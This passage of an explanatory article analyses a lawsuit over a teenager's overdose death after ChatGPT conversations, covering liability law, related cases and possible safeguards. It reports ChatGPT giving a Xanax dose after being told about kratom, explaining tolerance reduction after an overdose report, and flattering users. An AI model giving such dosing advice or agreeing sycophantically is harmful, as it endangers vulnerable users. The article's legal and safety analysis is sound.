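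OpenAI could argue, as it did against the Raines, that the user broke its terms. Nelson probably did, since the company's policies barred illicit activities. But a maker is normally still responsible for misuse it could foresee, and California courts are reluctant to let companies escape strict liability for injuries through contract terms. OpenAI's Model Spec of May 2024 used a question about taking fentanyl as an example, so the company plainly foresaw drug questions. It was also testing its models on health conversations before Nelson died.

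### Causation, alcohol and shared fault

OpenAI can be liable even if it wasn't the only cause of Nelson's death. Under California law, a defect or careless act must have been a "substantial factor" in causing the harm, meaning more than a remote or trivial one. An act or defect usually doesn't meet that test if the same harm would have happened without it.

OpenAI's best factual argument is probably that Nelson ignored ChatGPT's explicit condition that he not drink. The family can answer that a company should expect someone asking about drugs after midnight to have been drinking, and that relying on him to check the condition himself was a poor safeguard. The kratom is harder for OpenAI to defend, because Nelson had told ChatGPT about it and ChatGPT gave him a dosage anyway.

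The family would still have to show that the Xanax contributed to his death and that he took it at least partly because of ChatGPT. The published evidence doesn't settle the second point. The family could rely on the earlier conversations as well as the final reply. If months of advice had made him more confident about mixing drugs, ChatGPT could have been a substantial factor even if he would have taken Xanax that night without asking it. But it would be harder to prove that months of conversations affected his habits than that one reply led him to take the Xanax.

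Nelson's own choices could reduce the damages without defeating the case. Under California's general rule, as summarised by the state Senate Judiciary Committee, people are responsible for injuries they cause through carelessness, except to the extent that the injured person's own carelessness was to blame. Juries divide the fault by percentage, including in strict liability cases. If a jury set the family's losses at $10 million, the family would receive $6 million if Nelson were found 40% responsible and $2 million if he were found 80% responsible.

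The jury could also assign some of the fault to whoever sold Nelson the kratom or supplied the Xanax. OpenAI would then normally owe only its percentage of the damages for the loss of his companionship, and those damages could be most of the award.

OpenAI may not be able to argue that ChatGPT acted on its own. California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, which PPC Land misprints as 1741.46, bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI from claiming in its defense "that the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm". This law also took effect on 1 January 2026. Because it governs what defendants may argue in court, the family has a better case for applying it to a death in 2025 than for applying the licensing law, though OpenAI could still object that it changes the consequences of past conduct.

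The law probably won't decide the case either way. OpenAI hasn't publicly blamed ChatGPT's autonomy for Nelson's death. The law expressly lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people, and those are the arguments OpenAI is most likely to use.

### Whether ChatGPT's advice counts as a product

Strict liability applies only to products. According to George Mason University's slides *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), companies would rather have courts treat a chatbot as a service or a form of expression because products fall under a well-developed body of law that some people regard as "highly punitive".

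*Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991) gives OpenAI some support. Like Nelson's family, the two plaintiffs sued over information that turned out to be dangerous. They had relied on a reference book to pick wild mushrooms and became so ill that they needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court, applying California law, decided that product liability didn't cover the ideas in a book and that the publisher had no duty to check them.

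Unlike the mushroom publisher, which printed an author's work and gave every reader the same text, OpenAI built the system that wrote replies specifically for Nelson. The court in the mushroom case also distinguished books from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools. A program that calculates a dose from someone's weight is somewhat like a chart.

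More recently, the mother of a 14-year-old boy who killed himself sued the company behind Character.AI. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let her product claims go ahead where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. The judge also declined, at that early stage, to rule that a chatbot's output was protected speech. The slides quote a Politico writer who called the decision AI's "Big Tobacco Moment". But a trial court's ruling in Florida doesn't bind judges in California, and its distinction between design and ideas poses a problem for Nelson's family. The loss of refusals and the flattery are matters of design, but the suggestion to take Xanax looks more like the content of a reply.

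If the product claims fail, the negligence claims could survive, though OpenAI would probably raise free speech against those too.

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, protects websites from liability for content that other people provide. OpenAI invoked it against the Raines. Bergman told the Daily Journal that it is "not an issue" in Nelson's case because "we're not talking about third-party content". He is probably right, because ChatGPT generated the reply that suggested a dose to Nelson, even though it was trained on other people's writing.

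### The coordinated cases

Many of these questions may come up first in other families' suits. On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy of the San Francisco Superior Court approved coordinating 12 cases against OpenAI from several California counties. Coordination puts similar cases before one judge, who can settle shared questions once, such as whether ChatGPT is a product, while each family keeps its own claim. According to Tech Justice Law's *Case Update*, the cases will proceed together in San Francisco as Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding (JCCP) No. 5431.

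Seven plaintiffs made the request, and OpenAI supported it. Their lawyers include two of the groups now representing Nelson's family. Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint* shows that the Raines have different lawyers. The Raines, who had sued before the seven, opposed the request and had reason to fear that the newer cases would slow theirs down. Murphy paused all 12 cases until a coordination judge took over, which also delayed any ruling on whether the complaints were legally sound.

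Nelson's case isn't among the 12 because his family sued three months later. Lawyers can ask to add newer cases, and this one would be an obvious candidate because it has nearly the same defendants and concerns the same model. The proceeding's official title, "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases", also fits an overdose better than the title the lawyers first proposed, "ChatGPT Psychological Harm Litigation". OpenAI could still object that a dispute about medical advice raises different questions from one about suicide or delusions.

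It isn't clear whether the case has joined the coordinated cases. Tech Justice Law lists it as active in the San Francisco court, but the coordinated cases are in that court too. The listing shows no ruling or trial date, and no updates since the day the family filed the case.

At least one related case is proceeding separately. It was brought by the estate of a man who killed his mother and himself, allegedly under ChatGPT's influence. In April 2026 a federal judge in California refused to let a state case delay the suit, according to Law360's *Emily Lyons v. OpenAi Foundation et al* (2025). That ruling was about whether the two cases could proceed at the same time, so it doesn't show whether the estate is likely to win.

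Bergman had predicted more lawsuits over false medical information. In July 2026, some of the same lawyers filed another, Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026). According to FindLaw, it alleges that ChatGPT kept telling their client he was right when his doctors would have disagreed. The Florida Attorney General has also sued OpenAI and Altman under the state's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices.

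## Safeguards that might have interrupted the chats

Leila Turner-Scott and Angus Scott are seeking court-ordered changes to ChatGPT as well as damages. According to PPC Land, they want hard-coded refusals of questions about illicit drugs, automatic termination of conversations during a medical crisis, and comprehensive safety warnings. They also want ChatGPT Health paused until independent third parties certify it as safe. OpenAI has meanwhile added safeguards, mostly aimed at preventing suicide and protecting users under 18.

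Two of Nelson's conversations are good tests of these measures. On 17 May 2025 a friend used his account to report a huge Xanax overdose, and ten hours of drug questions followed. On 31 May Nelson asked whether a small amount of Xanax would help with nausea from kratom. Deseret News reports that his mother has complained that ChatGPT never flagged his conversation. OpenAI hasn't said what its systems detected, so she can only know that nobody contacted the family.

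### Pausing ChatGPT Health

Pausing ChatGPT Health could not have helped Nelson, because OpenAI launched it seven months after he died. But a pause would protect other people, and the emergencies the service missed in the Mount Sinai team's test are a reason for one. Meetali Jain, one of the family's lawyers, said in the Tech Justice Law press release that the service should first pass "rigorous scientific testing and independent oversight".

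If ChatGPT Health were paused, people would still take the same questions to ordinary ChatGPT, as Nelson did. When the family sued, ChatGPT Health still had a waitlist, according to Insurance Journal, while tens of millions of people were already asking ordinary ChatGPT about their health every day. Bloomberg Law describes the request more broadly, as a pause of "healthcare-related products". If that included ordinary ChatGPT's health answers, the pause would apply to chats like Nelson's, but it would also cut off millions of people with harmless questions.

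The family would also need someone to do the certifying, and California has since started to create a supply of people who could do it. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes two new laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, under which the state will certify outside evaluators of AI systems and keep a register of auditors. An evaluator who is good at testing software may know little about overdoses, so a judge would probably want toxicologists involved too.

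### Fixed refusals and warnings

A hard-coded refusal normally depends on a classifier, a separate program that sorts text into categories such as "asks for a drug dose". When the classifier finds a forbidden category, the software replaces the model's reply with a fixed message. OpenAI already had something similar. In August 2025 it wrote that it automatically blocked replies that its classifiers recognised as breaking the model's safety training, with stronger protections for minors and logged-out users. It admitted that some bad replies got through, usually because the classifier underestimated how serious they were. The Raines' suit, like the Lines complaint, contrasts OpenAI's handling of dangerous chats with its blocking of requests for copyrighted material, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

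A filter for illicit drugs might have missed Nelson's question on 31 May, since kratom was legal and he didn't say that he lacked a prescription for Xanax. Checking ChatGPT's reply would have worked better. A rule against stating any benzodiazepine dose to someone who has just reported taking an opioid-like drug would have blocked the reply however he worded the question. The rule would also have applied on 17 May, when ChatGPT suggested Xanax for nausea from kratom. It would not have caught the reassurance about his blurred vision, which contained no dose.

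Pharmacies use similar software to alert staff when a customer's medicines interact. The alerts are so frequent that pharmacists override many of them. A chatbot can't decide as safely which alerts to override, so its rule would have to cover a short list of clearly dangerous combinations. The rule should also let the chatbot give the warning and the number of a poison centre.

More warnings would probably have helped less than blocking the dosage advice, because ChatGPT had already warned Nelson that kratom and Xanax were dangerous together. A fixed banner outside the conversation would still have appeared when Nelson asked the model to leave out the dangers, as he did on 17 May. But he was asking about drugs so often that he might soon have stopped reading it.

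### Ending the conversation

Automatic termination would have been most likely to work on 17 May, when ChatGPT identified a life-threatening emergency in the first message, which could have triggered it. If the software had shown the advice to get help and then closed the conversation, ChatGPT could not have gone on to explain how to lower a Xanax tolerance in that chat.

But closing a chat takes away a source of help without changing the person's situation. The friend might have needed to know whether to lay Nelson on his side or what to do if he vomited. Anyone using the account could also have opened a new chat within seconds. Unless the software carried over the report of the overdose, the advice in the new chat could have been worse because it would have been given without the most important fact.

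A partial lock would avoid much of this. After a report of an overdose, ChatGPT could keep answering questions about first aid and getting to hospital, but refuse to discuss doses, tolerance or further drug use in any chat for the next day or two. The friend could still have got emergency advice, while Nelson would have been refused the dangerous advice. The lock would also refuse those questions from someone who had reported an overdose by mistake or was asking on behalf of a patient.

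It is less clear that a safeguard would have ended the conversation on 31 May. Nausea after a lot of kratom is worrying, but it looks less like an emergency than 185 tablets do. A system strict enough to end that conversation would have left a sick and probably drunk teenager alone after midnight with Xanax in reach.

### Sending dangerous moments to a more careful model

OpenAI chose instead to keep the conversation going but change the model. On 2 September, it announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before it answers. It said such models followed safety guidelines more consistently and were harder to manipulate. It was testing the system by the end of the month. In a statement reprinted by Willison (2025), OpenAI's Nick Turley said the switch was temporary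 and happened message by message.

This safeguard isn't limited by age, so it would have applied to Nelson, but how much it does about drugs is uncertain. OpenAI gives acute distress as an example of a trigger. The Decoder reported on outside tests in which even harmless emotional messages went to a stricter model, while a second model apparently handled requests for something that might be illegal. Some of Nelson's questions about Xanax might have gone to that second model. But his last question was calm and practical, so a system designed to detect distress or crime could easily have missed it.

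Message-by-message routing would also have been poorly suited to the 17 May chat. The first message was the most likely to trigger a switch, and ChatGPT answered it well without one. The bad advice came hours later, in reply to questions that sounded less urgent.

The published results are good but don't cover drugs. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that clinicians had compared replies from its updated GPT-5 model and GPT-4o in difficult conversations. They found that the updated GPT-5 gave 52% fewer undesirable replies about suicide and self-harm and 39% fewer about other mental health problems. In its September post, OpenAI did promise to recruit more clinicians with expertise in substance use.

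A chatbot could also make it easier to call for help. In August 2025 OpenAI planned "one-click access to emergency services". ChatGPT advised getting help on 17 May, but no one is reported to have called, and a button might have led someone to do so. It would have to connect to the right service. ChatGPT recommends 988, a suicide and crisis line, to people in the United States who express suicidal intent, but someone who has taken too much kratom needs a poison centre, or 911 if they are hard to wake.

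### Carrying a warning from one chat to the next

Nelson asked his last question two weeks after the conversation that included the overdose report. On 14 May 2026, OpenAI announced safety summaries, which are short notes on earlier danger. These could in principle connect two such conversations.

OpenAI tested the summaries on scenarios spread across several chats. Safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of harm to others. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. Factual accuracy matters for an account like Nelson's because more than one person used it.

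OpenAI limits the summaries to self-harm and harm to others, so they don't cover accidental overdoses. The report of 185 tablets might have counted anyway, because it looks like a suicide attempt. Nelson's December 2024 question about lethal amounts might also have counted, if the summary had lasted until May. There is a strong case for extending the system to overdoses, which would take little technical work compared with building it. However, OpenAI would then hold more notes about people's drug use.

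### Human reviewers and trusted contacts

In August 2025 OpenAI described a small team that reviewed conversations when the company's systems detected someone planning to harm other people. The team could ban accounts or refer an imminent threat to the police. OpenAI did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. If the same rules applied in May 2025, OpenAI had no reason under them to send Nelson's chats to a reviewer.

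OpenAI widened the role of its reviewers on 7 May 2026, five days before the family sued. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) explains how an adult user can name another adult for ChatGPT to alert. The contact has a week to accept the invitation. If automated monitoring later detects that the user may be discussing self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained reviewers then look at the case, normally aiming to finish within an hour. If they see a serious safety concern, ChatGPT sends the contact a short message by email, text or the app, saying only that self-harm came up and asking them to check in.

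A 19-year-old can use this feature, but it covers self-harm, which Nelson was trying to avoid. If it had covered overdoses and he had named his mother, an alert on 17 May, after an hour's review, would have reached her with about nine hours of the conversation left, and she could have gone to find him. On 31 May the alert might have arrived at around 1:20 a.m., when she was probably asleep and the Xanax could already have been affecting Nelson. At that hour a phone call would have been more useful than a text message, which might not have woken her.

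The harder problem is getting people to sign up for alerts. Until that month Nelson was hiding his addiction from his mother. He might have named a friend instead, or nobody, and he might have told ChatGPT less if he knew it could report him. The best moment to set up an alert was the evening of 30 May, when his mother knew about his addiction and they had just been to a clinic.

Many people don't know the feature exists. For NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), a producer opened a new account and wasn't told about it. When she asked about it, ChatGPT's voice mode suggested she was thinking of another app. OpenAI told NPR that the feature didn't yet work in voice mode, and that the chatbot may suggest it when someone types about suicidal thoughts. The company reported "good adoption" but gave no numbers. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns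 Hopkins, thought it would be ideal to offer it to all users before an emergency.

Human reviewers can also make mistakes. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes a woman's claim that OpenAI deactivated her stalker's account after flagging it for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity, and that a human team restored it the next day. One of his chats was titled "Violence list expansion". If her account is right, the reviewers reversed a correct decision. OpenAI suspended the account again in April 2026, and a San Francisco judge then kept it blocked, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. The ruling is some evidence that a court will order a safeguard quickly, but blocking one account is a much smaller step than redesigning ChatGPT.

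### Why an accurate detector still raises false alarms

Each of these systems has to identify a few people among a very large number of users. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. heise online's *ChatGPT* converts this to 1.2 million, assuming 800 million weekly users, but it describes the figure as a number of conversations, whereas OpenAI counted people. OpenAI has not published a similar estimate for drug overdoses.

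In this illustrative example, only the figure of 800 million users comes from a source. Suppose one user in 10,000, or 80,000 people, is in acute danger from drugs in a given week. A sensitive detector catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 0.5% of everyone else. A stricter detector catches 70% and wrongly flags 0.01%.

| | Sensitive detector | Strict detector |
|---|---|---|
| People in danger it catches | 76,000 | 56,000 |
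| People in danger it misses | 4,000 | 24,000 |
| False alarms | About 4 million | About 80,000 |
| Share of alarms that are real | About 2% | About 41% |
| Reviewers needed, at five minutes an alarm and 40 hours a week | About 8,500 | About 280 |

The sensitive detector raises no alarm for 99.5% of the people who are safe, but about 53 of every 54 alarms are false because safe people outnumber those in danger by almost 10,000 to one. If 0.15% of users were at risk of suicide, about 22% of the same detector's alarms for that risk would be real. OpenAI makes the same point in a footnote, comparing its detection of mental distress to testing for a rare disease.

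The real numbers could be worse, because the example counts each person once, while a detector that checks every message has dozens of chances a day to misjudge a heavy user like Nelson.

The acceptable number of false alarms depends on what an alarm triggers. If it only makes ChatGPT ask "Have you taken anything else, and is anyone with you?", four million unnecessary questions a week do little harm, so OpenAI could use the sensitive detector. It would need the strict detector before messaging someone's mother, and an even stricter one before sending an ambulance. The two questions would have been valuable on 31 May, when ChatGPT asked neither. Catching a message that reports 185 tablets doesn't require a statistical detector. ChatGPT noticed that message by itself, and its later replies needed to keep acting on it.

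### Protections that end at 18

Much of OpenAI's other work since Nelson's death could not have helped him. The parental controls it announced in September 2025 let parents link their account to a teenager's, switch off memory, and receive an alert if the system detects acute distress. Nelson's reported ages imply that he turned 18 between June and November 2023. His parents could therefore have used such controls while he was asking about homework, but he was an adult by the time he was asking about Xanax.

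On 20 January 2026 OpenAI began estimating users' ages. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) says the model estimates age from how old the account is, when its owner is usually active, patterns of use and stated age. If the estimate is uncertain, ChatGPT applies the protections for minors. A 19-year-old given these protections by mistake could have them removed by sending a selfie to an identity-checking company. The post lists protections against violent content, risky viral challenges and depictions of self-harm, among others, but doesn't mention drugs.

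OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes a version of ChatGPT for users aged 13 to 17, launched on 18 August. It has extra safeguards for "dangerous activities", which would plausibly include getting high on cough syrup. OpenAI also began publishing tests of how its models handle teenagers' questions about age-restricted goods.

| Safeguard | Date announced | Covers drug danger | Reaches a 19-year-old |
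|---|---|---|---|
| Routing to a reasoning model | 2 September 2025 | Possibly | Yes |
| Parental controls and alerts | 2 September 2025 | Only if the teenager seems acutely distressed | No |
| Age prediction | 20 January 2026 | Not listed | Only by mistake |
| Trusted Contact | 7 May 2026 | No, only self-harm | Yes, if set up beforehand |
| Safety summaries | 14 May 2026 | No, only self-harm and harm to others | Yes |
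| ChatGPT for Teens | 18 August 2026 | Probably | No |

Mixing kratom with Xanax doesn't become less dangerous when someone turns 18. Stronger protection for children is easy to defend, and adults have a better claim to make their own choices, but a rule against suggesting a sedative to someone who has taken an opioid-like drug would restrict an adult's freedom very little.

### What the law requires

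California's laws have the same two limits. SB 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026, made California the first state to regulate AI companion chatbots, according to TechInformed. Operators must disclose that the chatbot is an AI, have a protocol for responding to self-harm, and remind children every three hours that they aren't talking to a person. People who can show that a violation injured them have a limited right to sue. As an adult, Nelson would have received none of the three reminders a child would get during a ten-hour conversation like that of 17 May. It is also debatable whether a general assistant such as ChatGPT counts as a companion chatbot.

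Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, on the day he announced SB 243. It would have banned companion chatbots for children if they were foreseeably capable of certain harmful conduct. Any chatbot that writes its replies partly at random would have difficulty meeting that standard. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), Newsom vetoed the bill because such a broad prohibition might amount to banning children from using these chatbots at all.

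In September 2026 Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law. According to Lau and colleagues, it requires operators of companion chatbots to maintain crisis protocols and parental controls, and to undergo outside audits of child safety. The audits are the biggest advance, because an auditor could check whether a protocol works in the tenth hour of a conversation as well as in the first reply. But the audits concern children, and a calm question about nausea might not trigger a crisis protocol written for suicide.

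Congress has passed nothing comparable, and in September Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. Florida has gone further in court than Nelson's family, seeking to stop OpenAI from developing any new models without independent safety guardrails.
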